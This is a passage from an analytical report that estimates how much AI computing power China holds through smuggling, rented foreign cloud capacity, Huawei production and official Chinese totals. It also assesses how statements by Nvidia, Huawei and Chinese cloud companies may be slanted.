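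Epoch AI estimates that the servers in that one case amount to about 141,000 H100e, so a simulation could hardly keep treating 100,000 as a plausible figure for the whole year. Removing the low outcomes raises the median of those that remain. The 30% change in the estimate came entirely from what prosecutors had made public, since the amount of smuggling in 2025 was the same before and after the indictment. The indictment is also less definite than the headline sum suggests. It specifically alleges that $510 million worth of servers reached China, in April and May 2025, and no court has yet ruled on any of it.

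Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the most careful estimate so far, puts the computing power diverted to China at 660,000 H100e by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It uses two methods, one based on alleged cases of chips leaving legitimate supply chains and the other on the resale market inside China.

Epoch's first method starts with the alleged smuggling cases, which add up to about 282,000 H100e. Nearly 90% of that comes from two companies, Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed. Epoch doubts parts of both cases, and assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro chips and between none and all of the Megaspeed chips reached China. Taking the midpoint of each range leaves about 190,000 H100e, and a further 20% cut for overstated allegations leaves 150,000. Epoch then assumes that journalists and prosecutors have found about a quarter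 of all smuggling, which raises the total to about 610,000. This calculation is a simplified version of Epoch's simulation, which gives a median of 530,000.

The estimate depends almost entirely on the assumed 25% detection rate. Epoch thinks the rate could be as low as 10% or as high as 80%, which would change the estimate to 1.5 million or 190,000 H100e. It chose 25% partly by analogy with tax evasion, for which it assumes a detection rate of about 25%, and corporate fraud, for which it uses 33%. These are reasonable comparisons, but nobody has measured the rate for AI chips. At a 20% discount and a 25% detection rate, each H100e of newly alleged smuggling adds about three H100e to the estimate, and each one that turns out not to have been smuggled removes about three.

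The second method follows CNAS in multiplying the number of sellers by the volume each sells, then adds about a fifth for chips that don't pass through sellers reporters can find. It gives about 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The two methods' ranges overlap comfortably, which is unsurprising given how wide they are.

| Smuggled chips, in H100e | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
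|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) | 140,000 (17,500 to 780,000) | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) |
| 2025 | no estimate | 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Both years | no estimate | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

The CNAS column is Epoch's conversion of the CNAS chip count. The three estimates are similar in size, but they aren't independent, because ChinaTalk and Epoch both borrowed from CNAS and share its assumptions about sellers. The estimates also differ less in the number of chips than in computing power. Epoch's chip count is about 25% higher than ChinaTalk's, but its H100e figure is nearly 50% higher, because Epoch assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, which count for about 2.5 H100e each.

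Most evidence from the autumn of 2026 suggests a higher total than Epoch's. Grunewald cites a report in The Information, a technology news site, that a single intermediary helped move about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips into China, half of Epoch's total chip count. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, put restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China at more than 1.5 gigawatts. If that figure covers the power of whole data centres, it equals about 1 million H100e for a fleet of H100s, or about 1.8 million for a fleet of Blackwells. Both reports' figures extend past the end of 2025, so growth may explain some of the difference from Epoch's.

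However, Nvidia now says it has located substantially all of the Megaspeed chips it could not find in a late 2025 audit. If that is right, the hand-calculated figure above falls from 610,000 to about 435,000.

### How analysts estimate rented chips

Chinese companies have mostly been free to rent chips abroad that they are barred from buying, as long as the owner is not a Chinese company. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a $1.2 billion deal that gave Tencent access to 15,000 Nvidia B200s through a Japanese cloud provider, and says that Chinese customers have reserved much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia for five to seven years.

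Those 15,000 B200s amount to about 37,500 H100e, a sixth of the computing power China got from all the H20s it ever bought. Tencent is a listed company, so its audited accounts will eventually include what it pays, but only as one of many business costs. The chip count became public separately from those accounts.

ChinaTalk's estimate adds up deals and clusters of this kind. It gives each known project a range, which is narrow if someone has confirmed the number of chips and wide if not. It adds ranges for data centres in America, Europe and the rest of Asia, drawn from tender documents and press reports, then multiplies by a factor to account for undiscovered compute. The median result is 1,026,000 H100e, the largest item in the overall sum. ChinaTalk asked the four big American cloud companies what share of their compute serves customers with headquarters in China, and none would say.

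Cassia King, who writes for the newsletter The Substrate, tried to bracket the number instead. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, adds up what news reports have confirmed and gets about 670,000 H100e as a lower bound. The upper bound works down from the roughly 20 million H100e that the leading chip companies sold between 2022 and 2025:

- Taking away sales to China, and to companies that don't rent out chips, leaves about 16 million.
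- Taking away the compute that cloud companies set aside for the leading American AI developers leaves about 11 million.
- Sorting through the buyers whom Epoch AI's data does not identify leaves about 9 million that anyone could rent.

Chinese companies could rent 9 million H100e only if they outbid every other customer, and King expects the true figure to be near the lower bound. ChinaTalk's median is about one and a half times that bound, a small allowance for undiscovered deals in a market where sellers refuse to answer questions. Replacing ChinaTalk's figure with King's 670,000 would put the total for China at about 2.5 million.

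Whether to include rented chips in China's total depends on the purpose of the count. Epoch AI credits compute to the cloud company that owns it, so its data already include the million or so rented H100e under other companies. That suits a database of owners, but usage is the better rule for estimating what Chinese companies can train. ChinaTalk doubts that they can use rented chips abroad for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances, but this objection looks weak. The chips that train a model together sit in the same building, so the delay between Malaysia and Beijing hardly affects them, and the Carnegie Endowment notes that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centres. A reader of ChinaTalk's article suggested that China's limits on sending user data abroad are the bigger obstacle.

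A government can also cut off access to rented chips, unlike owned ones. Both estimates predate the US rule of November 2026 on remote access, so the figure for rented chips could fall substantially within months, while smuggled chips and Huawei's would stay in place.

The two rows may also overlap. A chip bought for a Malaysian data centre and then taken to China could be counted in both the data centre's capacity and an estimate of smuggling. This could matter because much of Epoch's case list comes from one cloud company, though the largest possible overlap from that company is about 111,000 H100e, or 4% of the total.

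### What customs records show

Customs data offer a check that doesn't rely on companies or court cases. When one country records an import, the other should record an export of about the same value. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, Epoch AI, September 2026) compares the two countries' records. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion leaving for China.

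At the prices in Epoch's list of smuggling cases, the missing $3.2 billion would buy about 130,000 to 180,000 H100e, a fifth to a quarter of Epoch's estimate for all routes. But such a mismatch can have innocent causes. Importing countries usually record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they think the goods are going. A server made in Malaysia and sold openly through a dealer in Hong Kong could create the same gap. Customs categories for servers also include machines without AI chips. The finding is consistent with large-scale smuggling, and it would be odd if smuggling on the scale Epoch estimates left no trace in trade statistics, but the gap can't establish how much was smuggled.

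Customs and production records suggest that about 10% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there, against 72% in the United States, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a summary page for its research. Epoch's count of owners, built on filings, gave companies in mainland China just over 5%. The two counts cover slightly different periods, and one goes by location and the other by owner, but the share roughly doubles when analysts track the chips instead of the sellers' revenue. ChinaTalk's three rows for chips inside China add up to 1.82 million H100e, or 9% of the 20 million sold worldwide, which is close to Epoch's 10%.

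Counting data centres one at a time, the other way to avoid relying on company accounts, works less well for China. Federal Reserve staff (2026) charted the world's large AI clusters and marked the Chinese figures as lower bounds, because the data cover few sites and the information about them is opaque. They left China out of their chart of planned clusters.

### The Chinese government's own totals

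Chinese officials publish a national figure for "intelligent computing power", meaning the capacity of AI chips, excluding ordinary servers and supercomputers. The industry ministry put it at 788 exaflops in June 2025 (an exaflop is a thousand petaflops). The speech that ChinaTalk's reader found on the National Data Administration's website gives 1,590 exaflops for the end of the year.

Neither headline total comes with the length of the numbers that the chips are working on, so the doubt between 8 and 16 bits applies to both. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, at which an H100 manages only about 67 trillion operations per second, is a third possibility:

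| Official total | If 8-bit | If 16-bit | If 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 788 exaflops, June 2025 | 0.40 million H100e | 0.80 million H100e | 11.8 million H100e |
| 1,590 exaflops, December 2025 | 0.80 million H100e | 1.61 million H100e | 23.7 million H100e |

The 32-bit reading is impossible because it would give China more AI compute than the leading chip companies had sold to the whole world. The 8-bit reading for December is hard to believe because it gives less than the 1.16 million H100e that Epoch AI got from legal imports and Huawei alone. The remaining reading, 16 bits, gives 1.61 million H100e.

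The official total should be compared with estimates of chips inside China, because a national survey of data centres would not include capacity that ByteDance rents in Johor. ChinaTalk puts the stock inside China at 1.82 million H100e with smuggled chips and 1.36 million without them, and the official total is between the two. Chinese officials could well be counting some smuggled chips, as selling them is legal in China once they have arrived. If so, the Chinese state and the American analysts agree to within about 12%, and the official total is not evidence of a large stock that the analysts have missed.

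The June figure weakens this support somewhat. The total rose from 788 exaflops in June to 1,590 in December, which at 16 bits means that China added 0.8 million H100e in six months. ChinaTalk estimates that Huawei has made about 0.7 million since the start of 2024, and that smugglers brought in 0.3 million in all of 2025. H20 sales had largely stopped by June. It seems more likely that officials widened the survey or changed the unit. A change of unit could explain the whole rise, since 788 exaflops at 16 bits and 1,590 at 8 bits are both about 0.8 million H100e. Until someone publishes the definition behind both totals, the December figure is weak support for the analysts' counts, and the rise since June is not evidence that China added computing power.

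### Counting the work instead of the chips

A day after its count of chips appeared, ChinaTalk published a second estimate based on demand rather than supply. Nick Corvino worked out how much computing China's AI services must be doing, then how many chips that would take. The two analysts did not compare figures until both had finished. ChinaTalk reports the same result for both, 2.8 million H100e.

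One half of the calculation covers running models. Corvino adds up chatbots, business customers, video generation, recommendation feeds, surveillance and other uses, and concludes that about 237,000 H100e must be working at any moment. The largest item Corvino singles out is business use, at about 50,000 H100e, which assumes Chinese demand is 40% of American demand. Some 300 million casual users need only about 1,000 H100e in total. Because chips that serve users are never busy all the time, Corvino divides the 237,000 by 55% and gets 431,000.

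The training estimate starts from the 2.788 million chip-hours that the Chinese company DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model. Corvino adds 50%, because of a suspicion that Chinese developers understate their computing, and scales the result up to all the country's developers, which gives 298 million chip-hours a year. A training chip that works for four months a year at 80% capacity provides 2,336 hours, so China needs about 128,000 of them. Together, the two parts of the estimate come to 558,000 H100e.

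That is a fifth of the final answer. The rest comes from one more division. Corvino assumes that only 20% of the chips China has ever bought are in use at a given moment, because others are in transit, waiting for installation or held in reserve:

558,000 ÷ 0.20 = 2.8 million

Assuming 10% gives an estimate of 5.6 million chips, and assuming 30% gives 1.9 million. Any chip count in between would have seemed to agree with the estimate. Corvino took the 10% to 30% range from conversations and other people's guesses, and says the result is very sensitive to it.

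The demand-side estimate also appears to count idle time twice. Corvino defines the 20% as the share of the whole fleet that is operating at a given moment, but the 558,000 already includes chips that are idle between requests or training runs. The number actually at work is 237,000 for users plus an average of 34,000 for training (298 million hours spread over a year), or 271,000 in all. Dividing that by 20% gives 1.4 million, so the estimate should be about half of what ChinaTalk published, unless "operating" means only that a chip is installed somewhere.

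Reports from inside the industry also make a 20% rate look strange. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* concludes, after a ten-day trip to Chinese AI companies, that compute shortages are holding them back. Firms that are short of chips would not normally leave four-fifths of them idle. They might if the idle chips were older models or Chinese chips that their engineers find hard to use for training, and Corvino says that training in China depends on its best chips, such as H800s and smuggled Blackwells. In that case, the 2.8 million figure is a poor measure of what Chinese companies can do with their compute, even if it is right. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* similarly warns that a single total gives only part of the picture, and restates the result as 2.5 to 2.8 million.

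Corvino's projections for the end of 2026 also show this weakness. If the use of AI models grows fivefold in a year, as it has globally, the same method gives China 11 million H100e, more than half of all the AI computing power sold worldwide through 2025. China has no obvious way of getting that many chips in a year. Its companies would more likely serve the extra users by reducing the computation their models need and leaving fewer chips idle, so the ratio of work to chips is not fixed. The agreement between the two estimates therefore adds little evidence. The second estimate does set a minimum, since China could not run the services it visibly runs on much less than half a million H100e.

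### How far the gaps can be bounded

People who count chips from filings accept most of this but argue that the gaps have limits, some of which come from the filings themselves. Nvidia originally sold every smuggled or rented Nvidia chip, and its accounts include the revenue. The chips missing from China's total therefore can't outnumber those that Nvidia and its competitors sold to buyers nobody can fully trace. King uses this reasoning to set an upper bound, starting from Epoch AI's revenue-based count.

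A database can also include estimates of what the filings miss alongside its other figures. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that Epoch added smuggled Nvidia chips to its data on chip owners on 30 April. Epoch's estimates of 1.16 million H100e from legal imports and Huawei and 660,000 from smuggling total 1.82 million, the same as ChinaTalk's figure for chips inside China. The totals match partly by chance. Both sources use the same numbers for legal imports and Huawei, but Epoch's higher smuggling estimate offsets the 200,000 H100e that ChinaTalk allows for smaller Chinese designers.

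These limits are enough to rank the countries. ChinaTalk's highest estimate for China is 4.8 million H100e out of about 20 million worldwide, while five American companies own 71% of the worldwide total. Even if those five owned every chip that Chinese companies rent abroad, they would have more than twice China's total left for everyone else.

The last section made a stronger claim for filings, that a government could use even an estimate with a large error to determine whether China has a twentieth of the world's compute or a quarter. The count of owners from filings gave about a twentieth, but ChinaTalk's median is a seventh, and the top of its range is nearly a quarter. The gap between the count and the top of that range is about as wide as the difference the method was supposed to detect. Nvidia's revenue cannot narrow it, because the uncertainty is about where chips went after Nvidia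 sold them, and that revenue puts no limit on Huawei's contribution.

The omissions also affect the trend. By Epoch's count from filings, China's stock grew nearly fivefold over 2024 and 2025 while its share of the world total fell. Smuggling was small before 2024, according to CNAS, so nearly all the smuggled compute arrived in those same two years. Adding Epoch's own figure of 660,000 for smuggling, China's stock grew about seven and a half times. The world's supply of new AI compute has been multiplying by about 2.5 each year, or a little over six times in two years, so China's share was probably rising.

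## The view that company statements are made to persuade

Another objection is that executives choose their words to get something, so chip counts based on those words will be biased. Audited revenue leaves little room for this, but analysts also rely on calls, interviews and speeches, for example to divide revenue between chip models or to judge how good Chinese chips are. In those settings, the speaker is usually addressing people with power over the company, such as regulators in Washington, officials in Beijing or investors about to buy shares.

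### What Nvidia wants from Washington

Nvidia would sell more chips if the US loosened its controls, and Jensen Huang has argued publicly for loosening them since at least early 2025. He says that Chinese chips are nearly as good as American ones and that the controls cost an American company a lot of money. Huang resigned as chief executive in November 2026 and returned 11 days later with the same position.

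- April 2025. In the month when the government required a licence for the H20, Huang said that "China is not behind" and called Huawei one of the world's most formidable technology companies, according to the news digest OODA Loop.
- May 2025. Huang told analysts that China's $50 billion AI market was "effectively closed to U.S. industry", a complaint that ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) sets beside Nvidia's financial interest in selling there.
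- September 2025. Huang said that China was "nanoseconds behind" the US in chipmaking.
- October 2025. Huang said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero and called US policy a "mistake", as Caixin's *U.S. Export Ban Wipes Out Nvidia’s China Market, CEO Says* (2025) reports.
- May 2026. Huang said that Nvidia had "largely conceded" China to Huawei, in an interview covered by eWeek's *Jensen Huang* (2026).
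- December 2026. Huang told two House committees that restrictions could leave Huawei with a protected home market, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026).

Huang was fairly open that his intended audience was policymakers. In *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China*, Ma (2025) quotes his follow-up to the October remark: "I can't imagine any policymaker thinking that that's a good idea".

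In *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI analysts Blablová and Rahman (2025) gave the most detailed answer to Huang's claim that China was "right behind us". They agreed that the gap was closing. The best Chinese chip was about ten times slower than the best Western one in 2018 and about three times slower by 2025. Huawei's Ascend 910C does roughly 750 trillion 16-bit operations per second, against 2,250 trillion for Nvidia's B200. But they also found that developers had trained over 90% of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 on Western hardware. They expected Chinese chips to stay at least a generation behind, and noted that Huang had personally lobbied President Trump before the government agreed to license H20 sales in July 2025.

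Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, challenged the "nanoseconds" remark in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*. His Council on Foreign Relations report, *China's AI Chip Deficit*, followed in December 2025, days after the Trump administration said it would allow H200 sales. According to Tom's Hardware, the report found that Huawei is several generations behind.

These critics have positions of their own to defend. McGuire worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, which wrote most of the controls. Dario Amodei, who opposes selling China any powerful chips, runs Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese companies that would use them. But their figures are more useful than Huang's, because other people can check them against specification sheets and published models, while nobody can check his "nanoseconds".

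### Lost sales and missing chips

Huang's figures for lost business are also on the high side. In April 2025 Nvidia expected to lose $5.5 billion on the H20, a figure Huang used with Trump. A few weeks later it booked a charge of $4.5 billion, and the next quarter it recovered $180 million of that by selling some of the chips outside China. Caution may explain the first estimate just as well as lobbying does, since companies prefer to announce a loss only once.

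The $50 billion market is harder to reconcile with Nvidia's other numbers. At Epoch AI's 2025 price for Hopper chips, that sum would buy 1.7 million to 2.3 million H200s in one year, or about four to five times the computing power that China has legally bought from foreign companies in total. Huang repeated the figure on a call in August 2025. On the same call, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*, Nvidia's finance chief put possible H20 sales in the coming quarter at $2 billion to $5 billion, or $8 billion to $20 billion over a year. Both may have been right, because Huang was talking about what Nvidia could earn with competitive products, while the finance chief was estimating sales of chips that Nvidia could ship soon and that Chinese customers were in a position to buy.

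The fall to zero was accurate for new sales at the time, since Nvidia had sold no H20s in China in the quarter to July 2025. But it is weak evidence about the chips already there. By ChinaTalk's count, Nvidia chips, including smuggled ones, still provide about half of the computing power inside China.

Sales also did not stay at zero. In August 2026 Nvidia told investors that licensed H200 shipments to Chinese customers had brought in less than 1% of the latest quarter's data-centre revenue. Data-centre revenue had been rising and reached $107.6 billion in the following quarter, so 1% of the earlier quarter's total would be at most about $1.1 billion, or 36,000 to 49,000 chips. Grunewald's estimate of 40,000 chips is consistent with this limit. An analyst who took "zero" literally would have missed these chips, though they add only about 2% to the stock inside China.

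Nvidia has the opposite interest on smuggling, because evidence that its chips reach China illegally strengthens the case for tighter controls. In 2025 Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". He answered questions from Congress under oath on 1 December 2026. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), a press release from the Republican majority, Huang did not deny that smuggling had occurred and would not say whether his earlier denial still stood. Bloomberg's *Jensen Huang Says Nvidia Chips Were Diverted to China, Reversing Denials* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Meeks, a Democrat, saying that Huang "now agrees that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China".

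Two days later Huang gave the Senate a more careful version. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said he believed Nvidia had never supplied restricted chips to a buyer it thought was sending them on to China. That is a claim about what Nvidia believed, so its truth doesn't depend on how many chips smugglers moved. Huang also told the House committees that he could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, the Singaporean company named in many of the smuggling allegations, so his sworn testimony did not provide a number.

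### The audiences of Chinese cloud companies

Nvidia's motives at least point in a steady direction. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu have to satisfy people who want opposite things.

Investors want to hear that a company's chip supply is secure. But a company that explains how it gets its chips may lose access to them, since the US government can close any route it learns about, as it did with rented chips in November 2026. The Chinese government, for its part, wants companies to buy Chinese chips. World Trade Scanner's *Nvidia CEO Says U.S. Export Controls* (2025) cites reports that China's internet regulator had told ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and buying Nvidia chips. Praising Huawei is also risky, because the US treats the use of its Ascend chips anywhere in the world as a possible breach of export rules. That may be why executives prefer the phrase "domestic chips" and seldom name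 a maker.

On Tencent's results call in November 2026, for example, James Mitchell assured analysts that the cloud business needed few chips, while Martin Lau, in Ganglani's account, told them that the new US rule "sets everyone back in China". Lau's remark deserves more weight because it gave investors bad news, although blaming a rule that also hits every competitor made that news easier to deliver. Mitchell's assurance also fits poorly with Tencent's capital expenditure that quarter, which was more than six times what it had been a year earlier.

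Alibaba's statements are harder to reconcile. *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips* (2026), in the state-owned Global Times, reports that the company was training its next Qwen model on chips it had designed. On the same call, Eddie Wu said it was "too early at this stage" to know how the US rule would affect Qwen. If Alibaba were training Qwen entirely on its own chips in China, a rule about foreign data centres would hardly affect it. The two statements are consistent only if some of the work, on this model or the next, still depends on foreign chips.

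Chinese cloud companies have reasons to overstate how much domestic chips do for them and to say little about the foreign chips they buy or rent. Their statements are therefore likely to distort estimates of the mix of domestic and foreign chips, and could make estimates of total compute too high or too low.

### Chip designers with shares to sell

Alibaba has another reason to sound optimistic because T-Head is heading for a listing. Wu told analysts that the company's progress on domestic computing was "already ahead of our original expectations" and that the Zhenwu M890 chip would be in full release in 2026 and the V900 and J900 in mass production in 2027. The schedule did not include production numbers.

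Optimism about Chinese chips can sharply raise share prices. In August 2025 the AI developer DeepSeek published one sentence saying that a number format it used was "designed for the next-generation domestic chips", and Chinese chip shares soared. Around the same time, Cambricon's share price passed that of the liquor maker Kweichow Moutai, long the highest on the mainland. Geopolitechs doubted that the sentence meant what investors assumed, but anyone selling shares that month had a reason not to correct them.

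T-Head's eventual prospectus should be better evidence than Wu's remarks, just as any prospectus is better evidence than a call. But it will come from people with an unusually strong reason to present the business well. An auditor will have checked the past sales figures but not the production plans.

### Huawei, modest and boastful

Huawei doesn't sell shares to the public, so it needs to persuade customers and governments rather than public investors. Its executives have both downplayed and promoted its chips, sometimes in the same speech.

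In June 2025 Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, that the company's best chip was still a generation behind American ones and that the US had exaggerated Huawei's achievements. The interview appeared while American and Chinese officials were negotiating over trade and export controls in London. Ren's modest assessment was convenient at the time because it undercut the case for further restrictions, though he may simply have believed it.

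In August Tao Jingwen, a Huawei board member, opened a festival at which Huawei Cloud sells services to businesses by saying that Huawei and other Chinese hardware companies should be able to largely overcome US limits on computing power. In September Huawei announced a system that joins thousands of its chips. Windows Central's *They're nanoseconds behind us* reports that Huawei claimed the links were up to 62 times faster than those of Nvidia's next system. The comparison was between whole systems, and Huawei's had 57 times as many chips (8,192 to 144). Huawei said its system had 6.7 times the total computing power of Nvidia's, which works out at about an eighth as much per chip. Eric Xu, the executive who presented the system, conceded that Huawei's individual chips were weaker than Nvidia's.

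Promotional speeches can still contain usable numbers. Tao said that Huawei Cloud had installed more than 238,000 Ascend cards in Guizhou province, with a total capacity of 75.8 exaflops, or about 318 trillion operations per second per card. Blablová and Rahman list the older Ascend 910B at 376 trillion 16-bit operations per second and the 910C at 752 trillion, so Tao was almost certainly counting 16-bit operations, and most of the cards must have been 910Bs or older.

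An H100 does 989 trillion such operations, so the Guizhou fleet amounted to about 77,000 H100e, a ninth of the roughly 700,000 that outside analysts attribute to Huawei in total. The card count sounded enormous, but the capacity figure Tao gave with it shows that the fleet was fairly weak. Both numbers come from a sales speech, but Tao had no obvious reason to make the average card look worse than it was.

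### What companies keep quiet

Some of the most useful facts are missing because the law allows or requires companies to withhold them. US accounting rules require a company to disclose that a customer provides 10% or more of its revenue, but not to name the customer. In the quarter to July 2025, two unnamed customers provided 23% and 16% of Nvidia's revenue. Since 2019, American companies have also been able to black out terms in the contracts they file, without asking the regulator first, if the terms are not material and the company keeps them private.

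Companies listing in Hong Kong normally refer to their largest customers and suppliers by letter, such as Customer A or Supplier B. The Shanghai exchange lets companies leave out trade secrets and state secrets. Cambricon told shareholders that one customer, which it did not name, provided about 79% of its revenue in 2024. An analyst can use Cambricon's revenue to estimate how many chips it sold, but not to find out whose data centres they went to.

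Chinese chip designers have another reason to hide the name of the foundry, the factory that makes their chips. In October 2023 the US added Moore Threads and Biren to its Entity List, which bars suppliers from selling them goods made with American technology without a licence. Naming a foundry in their prospectuses would draw US investigators' attention to it. Without the name, analysts cannot compare the designers' claimed sales with the number of wafers the foundry can produce.

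Rules that China introduced in March 2023 go further for companies listing abroad. A company needs official approval before it gives a bank, an auditor or a foreign regulator any document containing state secrets or the working secrets of government agencies. Other material whose release could harm national security or the public interest is subject to a separate procedure. Banks and auditors must keep working papers produced on the mainland there unless the authorities approve their transfer. The wording is broad enough that a cautious lawyer might advise a company to leave out a large state customer, or the exact capacity of a sensitive data centre, even if no official had asked it to.

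### Research on silence and tone

Accounting researchers have studied these habits for decades, mostly in American companies. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal surveyed 401 financial executives for *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005). Nearly three-fifths agreed that the risk of giving away company secrets was an important reason not to tell investors more.

Gow, Larcker and Zakolyukina (2021), in *Non-Answers During Conference Calls*, used software to find the questions that managers avoided on earnings calls. About 11% of questions got no real answer, a rate that hardly varied between industries or over time. Managers were less forthcoming when competition was intense, particularly about products. Before selling shares or bonds, they said more overall but were less willing to answer questions about future performance, which the paper attributes to fear of lawsuits.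 If Chinese companies behave the same way, T-Head will say more than usual about its past as its listing approaches, but be careful about its future.

Whether outsiders can learn anything from silence depends on how much it costs to speak, as Robert Verrecchia showed in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983). Here is a simplified version. Suppose companies' chip supplies are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and revealing a supply costs *c*, because rivals or regulators will make use of it. Investors assume that a silent company has the average supply of all the silent ones. If every company below some threshold *t* keeps quiet, that average is *t*/2. The company exactly at the threshold gains nothing either way, so:

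*t* − *c* = *t*/2, which gives *t* = 2*c*

If a company loses nothing by speaking, the threshold is zero and every company speaks, since silence would suggest that it had no chips. If a company loses 20 by speaking, those with supplies below 40 keep quiet, and outsiders can infer that their supplies are small. If the loss is 50 or more, no company speaks, and outsiders learn nothing from silence. Chinese companies that rent or smuggle foreign chips are probably close to this last case, because they could lose the chips by disclosing them. Alibaba's silence about foreign data centres is therefore not good evidence that it uses few of them.

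The research on tone is somewhat more encouraging. Price, Doran and colleagues (2012), in *Earnings conference calls and stock returns*, found that the balance of positive and negative words on a call helped predict the company's share price over the next 60 trading days, so tone carries information that investors do not absorb at once. Xuan Huang, Siew Hong Teoh and Yinglei Zhang (2014), in *Tone Management*, studied earnings press releases and isolated the optimism that a company's results could not explain. This unexplained optimism tended to precede lower profits and cash flow, and companies used more of it around share sales and acquisitions.

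It is much harder to tell whether a particular executive is misleading people. In *Detecting Deceptive Discussions in Conference Calls*, Larcker and Zakolyukina (2012) studied nearly 30,000 transcripts, marking a call as deceptive if the company later had to make serious corrections to the accounts discussed. Their models, based on executives' choice of words, did between 6% and 16% better than guessing. That is useful to someone trading thousands of shares, but almost no help in deciding whether to believe one remark about T-Head.

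### How much the law and a correction can do

Defenders of company evidence point out that lying to investors is illegal, and Nvidia's record supports them in part. Huang's sworn answers were more accurate than his earlier unsworn ones, and the formal report Nvidia filed in summer 2026 is more informative than "zero". In it, Nvidia said that Chinese restrictions had kept it from selling all the H200s the US had licensed, and reported a related charge of $0.4 billion.

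But the law mostly protects shareholders from statements that make a company look better than it is. *Disclosure Tone and Shareholder Litigation* (Rogers, Van Buskirk and Zechman, 2011) found that shareholders who sue tend to target optimistic statements. When Huang says that Huawei is formidable and that Nvidia has lost China, he makes Nvidia look worse, so shareholders have little reason to complain. The law is also more lenient toward opinions than toward statements of fact. The US Supreme Court held in 2015 that a sincere opinion in a share-offering document is not a false statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. The law therefore puts relatively little restraint on the claims that matter most for judging Chinese chips.

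The other defence is that readers can correct for a known bias. This works reasonably well for Nvidia, whose interests are plain, and best when two speakers with opposite motives discuss the same thing. Huang had reason to overrate Chinese chips in 2025 and Ren had reason to underrate them, so the true gap was probably somewhere between Huang's "nanoseconds" and Ren's generation. Epoch AI's figure, a threefold gap in speed, is closer to Ren's.

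Analysts usually find it harder to decide how much to correct a company's statements than in which direction. Nvidia's first estimate of its H20 loss was 22% above the charge it booked, but one case doesn't justify cutting every figure Nvidia gives about China by a fifth. Cloud companies speak to audiences that want opposite things, so an analyst may not even know whether to adjust their figures up or down.

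### Which way each speaker leans

A workable rule is to identify what the speaker wants and from whom, assume the statement is slanted towards getting it, and treat any number as the furthest the truth is likely to lie in that direction. For example, if Nvidia says it has lost $5.5 billion, the loss is probably no larger, and if it says few chips have leaked, the true number is probably no smaller. A remark that hurts the speaker's case, such as Lau's admission of delay, is better evidence than one that helps it. The adjustment for slant should be small for audited figures, larger for earnings calls and largest for interviews and speeches.

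| Speaker | Subject | Likely direction |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Quality of Chinese chips; its own lost sales | Too high |
| Nvidia | Chips smuggled into China | Too low |
| Chinese cloud companies | What domestic chips can do | Too high |
| Chinese cloud companies | Foreign chips, bought or rented | Too low, or nothing said |
| Chip designers before a listing | Future products and output | Too high |
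| Huawei, addressing customers | Its own chips | Too high |
| Huawei, while export controls are under negotiation | Its own chips | Too low |
| US officials defending the controls | Chinese chip production | Too low |

The last row applies to the Commerce Department's 2025 estimate that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year.

Motives can also change quickly, so the date of a remark matters as much as the speaker. On 17 November 2026, while Huang was out of office, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company would ship no more licensed Hopper chips to China, according to Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026). Congress was then investigating Nvidia's dealings with China, and stopping the shipments was an obvious way to ease that pressure. Two weeks later Huang was back in charge and telling Congress that Nvidia should be free to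 sell there. A forecast of H200 sales for 2027 would have been zero if based on Kress's remark and quite possibly large if based on Huang's.

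## Do suppliers' sales figures show where the chips end up?

Nvidia's reports include a table of revenue by country, which gives readers a source besides what Huang or Kress tells an audience. But the China figure is an unreliable guide to where chips end up, because a company can assign a sale to a country in several ways. Nvidia changed its method in 2025, which added billions of dollars to its reported China revenue without affecting where any chips went.

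In a hypothetical sale, an American cloud company's purchasing office in Singapore orders servers for a data centre in Malaysia, and the company then rents them to a developer in Beijing.

- By billing location, the revenue comes from Singapore, where the invoice goes.
- By shipping location, it comes from Malaysia.
- By customer headquarters, it comes from the United States.

All three answers are correct, and none of them is China. If the cloud company buys its servers from a Taiwanese manufacturer, Nvidia's customer is the manufacturer, and the headquarters method assigns the sale to Taiwan. US accounting rules let companies choose their method, provided they explain the choice.

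### The China line, before and after the change

Nvidia broke down its sales by customers' billing location in its annual reports up to the year ending January 2025, and in its quarterly reports up to July 2025. Since the quarter ending October 2025, it has used customers' headquarters location. It has never given a full breakdown by shipping location in these reports.

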